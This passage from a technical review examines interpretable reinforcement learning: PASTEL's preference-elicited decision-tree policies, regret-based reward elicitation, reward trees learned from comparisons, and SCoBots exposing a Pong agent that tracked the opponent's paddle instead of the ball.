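θ_new = θ + α · (o − σ(θ · (f_A − f_B))) · (f_A − f_B).

Here o is 1 if the user picked A and 0 if they picked B, and α is the learning rate. The logistic function σ gives the Bradley-Terry probability that the user picks A. The middle factor is therefore the prediction error, so the weights barely change when the current guess already gave the user's answer a high probability.

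Take a guess that gives reward and shallowness a weight of 0.5 each. Under this guess, A is worth 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 and B is worth 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.80. The predicted probability that the user picks A is σ(−0.25), or about 0.44. The user picks A anyway, so the error is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The attributes of the two trees differ by (0.2, −0.7), and with a learning rate of 1 the new weights are

reward: 0.5 + 0.56 × 0.2 = 0.61
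shallowness: 0.5 − 0.56 × 0.7 = 0.11.

A is now worth 0.57 and B 0.52, so A ranks first. The weight on shallowness changed more than the weight on reward because the user gave up a lot of shallowness for a small gain in reward.

To choose a question, PASTEL calculates what the weights would become after each possible answer. If the user picked B instead, they would become (0.41, 0.81). PASTEL then computes the cosine similarity of the two results, which is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity is 0.60 for A and B. For A and a similar tree that scores (0.85, 0.3), it would be 0.99, so the answer would make little difference. PASTEL averages the similarity over all its guesses and asks about the pair with the lowest average.

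Milani and colleagues took the idea of keeping several guesses from query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced in 1992. In the original method, the system asks the question on which the guesses disagree most. For example, a guess of (0.8, 0.2) puts A slightly ahead of B, while a guess of (0.3, 0.7) puts B far ahead, so either answer would count against one of them. PASTEL calculates the similarity for each guess separately and averages the results, so it doesn't look for such disagreement.

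A low similarity isn't quite a measure of how uncertain the answer is, although they interpret it that way. The two possible prediction errors, 0.56 and 0.44 in the example, always add up to 1, so the gap between the two possible sets of weights is always the learning rate times the difference between the trees' attributes, however certain the predicted answer is. In practice, the rule mostly favours pairs of trees with very different attributes.

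### Evolving new trees

PASTEL can create new policies, whereas most preference-learning systems can only rank options that already exist, such as films. Its policies are trees, which have no useful gradient, so it searches for new ones with an evolutionary algorithm. It runs the algorithm separately for each guess about the user's preferences, maximizing utility under that guess.

In every generation, small groups of randomly chosen trees compete, and the highest-scoring tree in each group becomes a parent. Two parents may then swap subtrees. Finally, each offspring goes through random mutations, which can

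- replace a node with a random comparison or action
- rebuild a subtree by imitation learning, using the data that reach it
- replace a whole subtree with a single action.

Suppose the last kind of mutation replaces the angular-velocity comparison in the two-comparison CartPole tree with "push right". The depth falls from 2 to 1, so on a scale where depth 10 counts as 0, shallowness rises from 0.8 to 0.9. Suppose also that the reward falls from 1 to 0.4. With weights of (0.61, 0.11), the tree's utility drops from 0.70 to 0.34, so the mutant will probably die out. With weights of (0.1, 0.9), its utility rises from 0.82 to 0.85, and it is more likely to become a parent.

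Measuring reward is the slowest part, because the system has to run each new tree in the environment. PASTEL saves time by choosing adaptively which trees to run. A session of 20 questions takes about five minutes, which Milani and colleagues consider fast enough to use while a person waits.

This combination of questions and evolution is much older outside reinforcement learning. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) lists about 20 such algorithms. The earliest, from 2003, already learned a linear weighted sum from pairwise comparisons.

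### What the simulations found

Milani and colleagues tested PASTEL on simulated users, not people. They created 35 users for each environment, each with different weights on the four attributes, and ran each user with three random seeds. The limit was 20 questions on CartPole and 40 on PotholeWorld.

They compared it with two baselines. VIPER returns the tree with the highest reward, without any questions to the user. Randomized Dueling Preference Selection (RDPS) keeps one tree as the current favourite, has the user compare it with a randomly chosen tree, and keeps the one the user prefers. RDPS never estimates weights, so a single careless answer can eliminate a good tree.

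The alignment score is the true utility of the recommended tree, rescaled so that the best tree the evolutionary algorithm finds when it knows the user's real weights scores 1, and the tree it finds for the opposite weights scores 0. The score measures how much PASTEL loses by having to learn the weights, but not how good the evolutionary search is, because a tree that the search can never find doesn't affect the scale.

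PASTEL scored much higher than both baselines in both environments, but the comparison with VIPER is not very informative. The researchers generated their users by dividing a total weight of 1 among four attributes in steps of 0.25. There are 35 ways to do this, and 15 of them give reward no weight, so VIPER can satisfy those users only by luck. A high alignment score also doesn't imply a competent agent. For a user who cares only about shallowness, the ideal CartPole tree is a single leaf that always pushes the same way and soon drops the pole.

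The researchers also removed parts of PASTEL one at a time. The table gives the average alignment scores with their standard errors.

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full PASTEL | 0.977 ± 0.004 | 0.987 ± 0.003 |
| Random questions | 0.971 ± 0.005 | 0.988 ± 0.003 |
| No Pareto filter | 0.967 ± 0.005 | 0.964 ± 0.008 |
| No new trees | 0.935 ± 0.004 | 0.887 ± 0.020 |
| All questions first, then evolution | 0.716 ± 0.047 | 0.986 ± 0.003 |

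Choosing the questions carefully made almost no difference. On CartPole, the version with random questions scored 0.001 higher, although Milani and colleagues describe a minor drop in both environments. Generating new trees mattered much more, especially on CartPole, where the score fell by 0.10 without them.

The oddest result in the table is the 0.716 on PotholeWorld, where asking all the questions first and then evolving new trees did far worse than never evolving any. Both versions asked only about the starting trees, so they probably learned similar weights. Those weights were good enough to choose among the starting trees, but evolving new trees to score highly under them can also produce trees that score well only because the weights are slightly wrong. Milani and colleagues attribute the result to a lack of good starting trees, which left the user comparing poor options in every question.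 Both explanations are reasons to alternate between questions and evolution, since the user then gets to judge the new trees and can correct the weights that produced them.

### When does it help to choose the questions?

In other studies, however, random questions did worse than questions chosen by an algorithm. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, simulated users with six attributes. Their best algorithms estimated the weights to the required accuracy in about 50 questions or fewer, while random questions hadn't reached that accuracy after 250. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) also reports that random questions significantly slowed learning and often made the results more variable.

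By contrast, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested five ways of learning a reward from comparisons. Choosing the questions had a clear benefit for three of them but not for the other two, including the paper's own method. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared selected with random preference data for language models.

Some of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Zilberstein's team required accurate weights, whereas PASTEL's score depends only on the tree it recommends, and many slightly different sets of weights would lead to the same tree. PASTEL also draws its random pairs from the Pareto frontier, where every question already involves some trade-off. Its selection rule mostly selects trees that differ a lot, which may not be much better than picking two at random. Testing PASTEL with a rule based on disagreement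 between the guesses would help show whether the choice of question or the choice of rule was at fault.

### How realistic are the simulated users?

The simulated users value exactly the four attributes that PASTEL measures and combine them the way PASTEL assumes. The experiments can therefore show that PASTEL recovers a user's preferences if its model of the user is right, but not whether that model is right. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that the data are synthetic and that PASTEL assumes preferences are linear and never change.

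The linear assumption can fail if, for example, a user wants the shallowest tree with a reward of at least 0.8. If the choices are A, B and a new tree D that scores (0.8, 0.5), D is the best choice for this user, because B's reward is too low and A is deeper. But no positive weights on reward and shallowness rank D first. The point halfway between A and B is (0.8, 0.55), which matches D on reward and beats it on shallowness, so at least one of A and B always scores higher than D. PASTEL would therefore recommend a different tree, even if it showed D to this user many times.

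The designer could fix this by adding a yes-or-no attribute, "reward is at least 0.8". If this attribute and shallowness each have a weight of 1, D scores 1.5, A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.9. Milani and colleagues point out that, in general, well-chosen attributes can capture non-linear preferences. However, the designer would have to know the threshold before asking the user anything.

Quadt and colleagues instead learn such thresholds by fitting a decision tree to the preferences in the user's answers. The model comes from an earlier paper, *DT-PBO* (2025). The tree divides the possible attribute values into regions and ranks the regions by how much the user seems to like them, but it doesn't choose actions.

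To place a split, their algorithm scores each possible threshold. It counts the comparisons in which the winner is above the threshold and the loser below, subtracts those that go the other way, takes the absolute value and divides by the total number of comparisons. Suppose three options have values of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on some attribute, and the user prefers 0.4 to both of the others and 0.2 to 0.8. A split at 0.3 separates one winner above from its loser and one winner below from its loser, so its score is 0. A split at 0.6 separates two winners from their losers, both with the winner below, so its score is 2/3 and the algorithm splits there first. It then splits at 0.3 to account for the remaining comparison, and the best region is between 0.3 and 0.6.

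They tested the method with 50 artificial users on each problem. Unlike PASTEL's, these users don't follow the learner's model, and some have sharp thresholds below which they strongly dislike an option. The method was better at finding the user's favourite option than an opaque preference model and an earlier tree-based one, although the average option in its final pool was slightly worse. The problems were standard optimization benchmarks and a car-design task, so nobody knows yet how well it would work for choosing an agent's policy.

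To test PASTEL with noisy answers, Milani and colleagues ran CartPole with β set to 10, 30 and 50, and labelled these settings easy, medium and hard. But in their formula, a larger β makes the user's answers less random, so the hard setting has the most consistent users. If one tree is better than another by 0.1, the user picks it 73% of the time at β = 10, 95% at β = 30 and 99% at β = 50. Either the labels are reversed, or the experiments used a different formula from the printed one.

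If the printed formula is right, no experiment gave PASTEL noisier answers than the main one did, so its claimed robustness to noise is largely untested. A more demanding test would set β to about 1, where the user would pick the better of these two trees only 52% of the time.

### What the user can check

PASTEL shows the user what it has learned as one weight per attribute. A user who cares a lot about shallow trees and sees "reward 0.61, shallowness 0.11" can tell something has gone wrong. The user can also see the attributes of every tree on the Pareto frontier, its score under each guess and which guess selected it. RDPS shows only its current top choice, without explaining why it was chosen.

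The weights are easy to read but can still mislead. Quadt and colleagues point out that weights are hard to interpret even in a simple weighted sum. Two of PASTEL's attributes, depth and number of leaves, are closely related because a tree of depth d can have at most 2^d leaves. If shallow trees in the pool nearly always have few leaves, it is impossible to tell from the user's answers which of the two the user cares about, and PASTEL may put the weight on the wrong one.

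In the simulations, the estimated weights quickly moved towards the true ones and then levelled off. Milani and colleagues expected this, since more answers add little once the weights are good enough to rank the trees. But this means the system can choose the right tree even when its weights describe the user's preferences inaccurately.

They warn that interpretable tools can give people a false impression of understanding, and that people may trust a system more just because it is labelled "interpretable", without ever using its means of oversight. The apartment-price experiments partly support this worry, since people who could see a model's weights were worse at catching its large mistakes. They also list ways the questioning itself can fail. The user may misunderstand their role, the weights may represent the user's preferences poorly, or the final tree may not satisfy them.

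Displaying the weights and the final tree's attributes is meant to help users notice such failures, but it is still unclear whether it does. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback much more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy.

### Evidence from real people

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated PASTEL independently or tested it with real users. Milani and colleagues say they chose not to involve people, partly to avoid burdening participants with a study of limited benefit. But researchers have tested similar methods with people.

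In the closest recent test, Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare hypothetical outcomes of a national policy for allocating donor hearts. They argue that earlier surveys confused means with ends by asking which of two patients should get an organ. Their questions instead describe each policy by six overall results, such as life years gained per donor and survival on the waiting list. In one question, option B meant 692 fewer waiting-list deaths a year than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from disadvantaged communities.

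Participants answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. They then answered ten random questions that the system hadn't learned from, and the learned weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. Accuracy rose to 80.0% without the cases that participants called too close to decide, and to 91.2% if wrong predictions counted as correct when the two options were within 0.1 in estimated utility. The last measure is lenient, but it suggests that many errors involved near-ties.

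The researchers also gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations, in case the explanations revealed preferences that a weighted sum can't express. Among the 13 participants who wrote explanations, the weighted sum predicted 82.3% of answers correctly, compared with 79.2% for the best language-model method. This gives some support to PASTEL's assumption that a weighted sum can represent preferences, but the sample was only 13 people, and a better predictor might still detect something the weights miss. The study also excluded participants who gave up, typically after about eight questions, so its results describe people willing to finish. PASTEL's limits of 20 and 40 questions may be too high for some users.

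The researchers then optimized a neural network policy for the average weights. So users can state preferences about a policy's results even if nobody can read the policy. The tree matters for preferences about depth, leaves or which features the policy uses, but the researchers in the heart study didn't ask about preferences like these.

The best evidence on that kind of preference comes from an experiment outside reinforcement learning. In *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) had 61 engineering students steer an evolutionary search for formulas that predict house prices or credit risk. During the search, which ran for about ten minutes, each student repeatedly chose whichever of two formulas they found more interpretable. A neural network trained on these choices guided the search toward formulas similar to the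 chosen ones.

Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own session with about equally accurate ones from searches that had used a standard measure, without knowing which were which. For the simpler formulas, the students had little preference for either kind. For the more complex house-price formulas, they preferred their own over those from a search that minimized size, by about 20 percentage points. On the credit data, they preferred the size-based formulas by about 7 points.

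Personalization may have helped so little because the students mostly agreed. Virgolin and colleagues compared how different students' networks ranked about 9,000 formulas, on a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 is what random orderings would give. The average was 0.13, though a few pairs of students differed a lot. If people's tastes in trees are this similar, sensible default weights for depth and leaves might serve most users nearly as well as personal ones.

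The right default might depend on the task, though. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, included people in the optimization and found signs that people favour different measures of simplicity on different datasets. The students in the formula experiment also didn't know what the variables stood for, so they could judge only a formula's form. People who know what the features mean may disagree more, because they can also have views about which features a policy should use.

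## How do named features help a system learn the reward a user has in mind?

PASTEL asks users about finished policies. A more common approach is to learn a reward and then use an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a policy on it. If the reward consists of named features, the system can ask the user about each feature separately.

The simplest reward over named features is a weighted sum, like PASTEL's utility. Boutilier (2014), in *CSC2534 Lecture3*, describes cars that differ in color, body and power. Three colors, four bodies and three engines make 36 cars, but the buyer has to supply only a score for each of the ten options and a weight for each of the three attributes.

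A weighted sum fits only people who value each attribute independently of the others. A car buyer like this would be indifferent between two coin tosses, one for a powerful red car or a weak grey one, and the other for a weak red car or a powerful grey one, because both tosses give the same chance of each color and each engine. Someone who wants a powerful engine only in a red car would prefer the first toss, and no set of weights can represent that preference.

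### Asking only about the rewards that matter

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid asking users for exact numbers by leaving most rewards vague. Their system starts with a lower and an upper bound on each reward and narrows the range with yes-or-no questions of the form "is this worth at least b?"

The system uses regret to choose a policy and to decide when to stop asking. A policy's regret under a given reward is how much less it earns than the best policy for that reward. Its maximum regret is the largest regret it could have under any reward that fits the answers so far. The system picks the policy π with the smallest maximum regret:

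min_π max_r [ V_r(best policy for r) − V_r(π) ],

where V_r(π) is the total that π earns under reward r.

Suppose a cleaning robot has two possible policies. The fast one cleans ten rooms a day but makes noise all day, and the quiet one cleans six rooms and leaves four hours of silence. The owner values a clean room (room) at between 1 and 2 points and an hour of silence (silence) at between 0 and 4. The fast policy earns 10 × room and the quiet one earns 6 × room + 4 × silence, so the quiet policy earns 4 × (silence − room) more.

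The system asks whether an hour of silence is worth at least 2 points, the midpoint of its range.

| Policy | Maximum regret before asking | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 × (4 − 1) = 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Quiet | 4 × (2 − 0) = 8 | 0 | 8 |

If the owner answers "yes", silence is worth at least 2 and a room at most 2, so the quiet policy can't be worse. The system can stop there, even though it still doesn't know whether silence is worth 2 points or 4. If the owner answers "no", the fast policy becomes the better choice, with a maximum regret of 4, and the system may need to ask more. (The table leaves out policies that mix the two at random.)

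Regan and Boutilier note that the system can turn the question into a choice known as a standard gamble, so the owner needn't think in points. If the owner already values one outcome at 0 and another at 4, a coin toss between them is worth 2. The system can then ask whether the owner would rather have an hour of silence for certain or the coin toss.

Most earlier work on uncertain rewards used maximin, which picks the policy with the best worst case. Before the question, maximin would choose the fast policy, because it earns at least 10 points, while the quiet one might earn only 6. But the owner could then earn up to 12 points less than with the better policy, instead of up to 8 less.

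Regan and Boutilier compared two ways to choose the next question. One halves the widest remaining range. The other multiplies each range by how often the relevant situation comes up, under either the current policy or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, and halves the range with the largest result. Suppose the robot might also earn 0 to 10 points for watering a plant on a balcony it can't reach. The first method would ask about the plant straight away, while the second never would.

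On random tasks with ten states and five actions, and therefore 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It found a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, but needed the remaining questions to prove that the policy was good. The second method reduced regret faster than the first, even though it left more uncertainty about the rewards. By the end, the total width of the ranges was still 68% of its starting value, compared with 16% for the first method.

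A larger task, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. The second method's questions covered only 12% of them, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. When the method used maximin instead of regret, its questions covered 68%.

All the answers were simulated and correct. One wrong "no" about silence would permanently rule out every value above 2, so the guarantee depends heavily on reliable answers. The exact calculation was feasible only for small tasks, but an approximation was much faster and had an average error well under 10%.

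People may also confuse how good a situation is in itself with how good it is as a step towards something else. An owner might give the robot points for standing in a doorway because that is how it gets to the next room, but the robot may then never leave the doorway. Weng and Zanuttini, in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, instead ask a tutor to compare whole sequences of rewards. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking about summaries of behavior that count relevant events, such as "six rooms and four hours of silence". In *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, they adapt the method to rewards that are sums over features, so that an answer about one feature applies to every state that has it.

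### Computing a policy for every weighting

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one per feature. The system first finds the best policy for each way of weighting these numbers, and the user then picks a weighting or picks a policy directly.

For the cleaning robot, suppose silence has a weight of w and rooms have a weight of 1 − w. The fast policy is worth 10(1 − w) and the quiet one 6(1 − w) + 4w. The two are equal at w = 0.5, so the fast policy is best below that weight and the quiet one above it. The owner only has to look at two policies and can switch between them later without retraining.

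A third policy that cleans eight rooms and leaves one hour of silence would never appear on this list, although it is on the Pareto frontier, because no weighting ranks it first. PASTEL's weighted sum has the same limit.

In *Inverse Preference Elicitation*, Lizotte (2011) applies the approach to choosing antipsychotic drugs. He argues that the available data don't justify recommending a single treatment to everyone, and proposes a decision aid that covers all preferences at once.

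Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, collect the policies that are best for at least one possible reward, and find that a small subset gives a close approximation to minimax regret. But the full set is generally so large that using it saves no time overall, as they acknowledge in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. In that paper, they add and remove policies while the user answers questions. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, also combine computing policies with eliciting preferences, using a set of preferences to find the unknown weights.

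### Asking which feature mattered

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the standard method of comparing pairs needs more than 700 comparisons to teach a robot something as simple as walking forward. Their method, which doesn't need named features, lets people compare groups of video clips, and it led experts to express 86.7% more preferences than with pairs.

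If the features have names, the system can also ask why the user made a choice. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot prefers day A to day B, and day A had two more clean rooms and one more hour of silence. The system learns almost nothing from this answer, because day A was better on both counts. Suppose the owner then adds that the silence mattered most. If the owner means that the extra silence added more value than the extra rooms did, one hour of silence is worth more than two clean rooms. The quiet policy is better whenever an hour of silence is worth more than one clean room, so this answer is enough to choose that policy.

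In 2018, Basu and colleagues added questions like this to comparisons and found, in simulations and with real users, that the richer questions provided more information faster. The same year, Bajcsy and colleagues applied a similar idea to people who correct a robot by pushing its arm. A push meant to keep a cup level may also accidentally move it away from the table, so their robot infers which single feature the person most likely meant to change and updates only that one. People taught the robot better this way than when it updated every feature, especially if several features needed correcting.

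*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* also draws conclusions from the features a user doesn't mention. Its main example is a forager who chooses between mushrooms that differ in texture, color, shape, height, weight and smell. The system asks which mushroom the forager prefers, which one is better on each feature, and which features decided the choice. It assumes that any feature the forager leaves out didn't matter, so it swaps that feature's values between the two mushrooms and records the same preference for the new pair. If only color mattered and the mushrooms differ on the other five features, the system can swap some or all of those five in 2⁵ − 1 = 31 ways. Adding the original pair, one answer gives 32 comparisons.

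With simulated foragers, this method learned an accurate reward from fewer mushroom pairs than comparisons alone required. It helped most when only one of the six features mattered. The number of answers it saves depends on how many features the user ignores. The researchers report that the richer questions did not significantly increase real users' effort.

The swaps can introduce errors, though. Suppose a forager picks a mushroom that is tastier and also slightly heavier, but mentions only the taste. The system will record that the forager would still pick it if it were the lighter one, which may be false. The researchers limit such errors by swapping only the values within the pair being compared, instead of assuming that the feature never matters. The method also assumes that people have preferences about features separately from the whole object. The tests involved single choices, not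 long sequences of actions.

*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets a user who compares two robot behaviors also type a comment, and a large language model identifies which features the comment refers to. The system then highlights the moments where those features come up and treats them differently when it learns the reward. The user doesn't have to go through a list of features, but the system depends on the language model to match a loose remark to the right name.

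### How comparisons become a reward tree

A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "altitude doesn't matter unless it falls below 50". A neural network can, but people can't read it. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* introduced a compromise called a reward tree, which looks like the policy trees in earlier sections except that each leaf holds a number of points instead of an action.

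People compare pairs of episodes, usually as short videos, and the system builds the tree in four stages:

1. Give every episode a score, so that episodes people preferred tend to score higher.
2. Divide each episode's score equally among its time steps.
3. Grow a tree that splits the time steps by named features. The reward in each leaf is the average score of the time steps that fall there.
4. Remove splits that don't improve the tree's predictions enough to justify its size.

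Suppose episode A scores 10 and episode B scores 0, and each lasts ten steps. Splitting each score evenly across its steps makes every step of A worth 1 and every step of B worth 0. If the pole is upright for eight steps of A and two steps of B, the "upright" leaf gets the average value of those steps, (8 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.8. The "leaning" leaf gets (2 × 1 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.2. The tree then gives A a total of 6.8 and B a total of 3.2, so it correctly ranks A above B. But leaning still earns some reward, only because a good episode included some of it.

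The researchers tested the method on a maze with food and lava, a pendulum, a lunar lander and a small car that has to reach a goal. They used 600 to 620 comparisons per task, which take a person about an hour. When each task's original reward determined the answers to these comparisons, agents trained on the trees did as well as agents trained on the original reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and slightly worse in the maze and lunar lander tasks.

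When answers from 62 people were pooled, learning still worked almost as well on the lander and pendulum tasks but failed on the maze and car tasks. The two tasks that succeeded were the ones participants had ranked as easier to give feedback on.

### Trees against neural networks

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) moved on to a harder problem, handling a simulated fast jet. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) reports the same experiments, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The jet has to follow another aircraft in a straight line, chase one that turns erratically, or approach a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 named features, such as altitude, distance and roll angle.

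The new version also chooses the tree's splits to reduce the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, whereas the original chose them to group time steps with similar scores. The table gives the median loss over ten runs, on a scale where 0 matches an agent that uses the true reward and 1 matches random flying.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new rule | Tree, original rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
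| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The new trees had only about 20 leaves and did nearly as well as the networks on two of the three tasks. A negative loss means that the agent did better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave it more guidance along the way. The trees did worst on Follow, the only task whose true reward is a plain weighted sum. A tree can only approximate such a sum in steps, whereas three weights would have expressed it exactly and been even easier to read. Bewley and colleagues suspect that the gap between trees and networks closes as rewards become less linear, but say this needs more tests.

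Each run used 1,000 comparisons, but performance didn't drop much with only 250. It also held up until about 20% of the answers were wrong. But a formula generated every answer, and no pilots took part.

### What reading the trees exposed

A readable reward can help people see what went wrong in a case like the failed car task, where agents sometimes drove to the goal and sometimes ignored it. The first two splits in the reward tree sensibly gave the car the most points for being very close to the goal and a few for being fairly close. The other splits penalized it for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and rewarded it for facing away from the goal.

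The corridor came from the training data. The car always starts facing right, so it reaches goals on the right more easily, and in most of the successful episodes it drove straight ahead. Because the method spreads credit evenly over an episode, it credited driving straight for the success. Researchers call this causal confusion. The method failed in the maze for a similar reason. Nearly every episode that reached the top third went on to the food, so the tree rewarded the whole area and the agent had no reason to continue to the food.

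In another test, one person gave feedback on the lunar lander while the agent was still learning. The first tree rewarded being near the ground at any speed, and the agent crashed. In a second run, the researchers spread the same number of comparisons over more of the training, so the person saw more of the agent's later behavior. The new tree penalized descending faster than 0.55, which led to soft landings.

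In the jet experiments, Bewley and colleagues examined a tree with 17 leaves from the Chase task. The true reward has a large penalty for flying below an altitude of 50, and the learned tree contained this threshold. The agent flew below it in only 8 of 500 flights. The true reward also favors a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, but the smallest distance threshold in the tree was 43.3, so the tree gave the same reward at distances of 20 and 40 when the other features were equal.

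They could also trace each leaf back to its evidence. The low-altitude leaf was based on 30 time steps from four flights. The simulated judge preferred the flight that stayed higher in all 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighboring leaf. Another leaf was based on a single time step of one good flight, and its reward was probably a mistake. A user could answer a few more comparisons about such a leaf.

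In all these cases, researchers who knew the true reward found the faults. It is easy to notice that 43.3 is too large if you know the answer is 20. A pilot would have to notice that a rule they had never put into words was missing, and neither study tested whether people can do that.

### Reward trees that learn from images

These trees need a list of named features. Kalra and Brown (2023) tried to do without one in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, where they used comparisons to train soft trees directly on images. After training, the reward can be a blend of all the leaves or the value of the single most likely leaf, but only the second option lets a reader trace a reward to a few decisions.

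Kalra and Brown began with CartPole, where they represented the learned reward as a decision tree with only pole angle and cart position as inputs. The simulated preferences favored keeping the pole upright and the cart on the track. But in the training episodes the pole nearly always fell long before the cart could leave the track, and the trained tree had a clear rule for the angle and none for the position. Agents trained on it still got a perfect score. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because nothing looks wrong until conditions change. When the cart started at the edge of the track, these agents' average score dropped from 200 to 8, while agents trained on the true reward averaged 172.

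The table compares the trees with neural-network rewards. Each square in the digit grids shows a handwritten digit worth that many points. The figures for these grids are percentages of the best possible score. For the two Atari games, the figures are averages over the middle half of the runs, using the better of two versions of each tree.

| Task | Tree, single leaf | Tree, blend of leaves | Neural network |
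|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200 | 191 | 156 |
| CartPole, starting at the edge | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| Digits 0 to 3 | 95% | 98% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0 to 9 | 93% | 97% | 98% |
| Breakout | 17 | 29 | 49 |
| Beam Rider | 64 | 95 | 255 |

On the small digit grid, the tree had three decisions, and Kalra and Brown could display each one as a picture of the pixels it responds to. One decision separated 1s from 2s by the vertical stroke in the middle. The tree for all ten digits was four levels deep, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the digits.

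For the Atari games, Kalra and Brown looked at the screens that each decision in the reward tree sent most strongly to the left or right. In Breakout, the tree seemed to reward screens with missing bricks rather than the moment when the ball hits a brick. In Beam Rider, it gave no reward for destroying an enemy ship, apparently because the yellow flash that follows also appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to the edge of the screen and never fired. The neural-network reward led to the same behavior, but Kalra and Brown could discover that only by training an agent on it, whereas they had spotted the tree's fault before training.

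Still, two screens can differ in many ways, so "missing bricks" is a guess about what the tree responds to, whereas a rule like "altitude below 50" needs no guessing. The trees also did best on both games when they blended all their leaves, but nobody can trace that version. Without named features, the tree structure made these rewards only partly readable, and they performed worse than the networks.

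### A readable reward with an opaque policy

None of these reward trees chooses an action. The jet agent, for example, uses five neural networks to predict what will happen next, then searches for the ten-action sequence that would earn the most reward. A pilot couldn't tell whether the jet would turn left or right just by reading all 17 leaves of the Chase tree.

Reading the reward also doesn't show how well the agent has learned to pursue it. The car's tree gave the most points for reaching the goal, but the agent often collected moderate rewards elsewhere instead. The researchers found this by counting how many time steps the agent spent in each leaf. They also turned these counts into short written report cards for single episodes. Time spent in a leaf is a policy attribute in the sense used earlier, so the names in a readable reward can be used to describe what an opaque policy does,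 but not to explain why it does it.

A readable policy and a readable reward reveal different faults. In CartPole, neither the two-comparison policy nor Kalra and Brown's learned reward uses the cart's position, so an agent may run off the track in either case. A designer can see the policy's fault in its tree and fix it by adding a branch or by training with the cart near the edge, since the score already penalizes leaving the track. More training wouldn't fix the fault in the learned reward, because that reward doesn't penalize running off. Someone who read only a policy trained on it might notice that the policy didn't use the cart's position, but couldn't tell whether the reward or the training was to blame.

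Kalra and Brown argue that understanding the reward matters more than understanding the policy, because a policy shows only what triggers an action, not why the agent learned it. A reward can also carry over to a robot with a different body, while a policy is tied to the body it was trained for. But the policy is what runs. An owner who edits a branch of it knows exactly which action will change, but after editing a leaf of the reward, they have to retrain the agent and see what it does. A readable reward and a readable policy could be combined, but all the agents in these reward-tree studies used neural networks to choose their actions.

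## Do readable policies reveal and fix faults that opaque ones hide?

The researchers who found faults in reward trees already knew the true reward, so they knew what to look for. Unsuspected faults are harder to find. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found one in Pong, a game that researchers had used for years to test agents.

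### An agent that ignored the ball

Their agents, called SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents), get from the screen to an action in three steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, previous position and size.
2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from these properties, such as the horizontal distance between two objects or the speed of one.
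3. A decision tree picks the action from the relations and, if needed, the properties.

In a skiing game, suppose the extractor puts the skier at horizontal position 60 and the left flag of the next gate at 80. The distance of 20 pixels exceeds the tree's threshold of 15, so the agent steers right. A tree that had only the two positions would need many comparisons to approximate this subtraction. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse on six of nine Atari games. Agents that used a neural network for the third step did much worse on only one, since a network can do the subtraction itself.

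The researchers train a small network on the relations and then distil it into a tree with VIPER. Because the tree learns from the network rather than directly from reward, it can inherit the network's faults.

In Pong, two paddles move up and down on opposite sides of the screen, and the agent scores when its opponent misses the ball. One SCoBot used a decision tree that chose moves based on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996 between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, so an agent that copies its opponent's height will nearly always be close to the ball's height. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle the more reliable cue.

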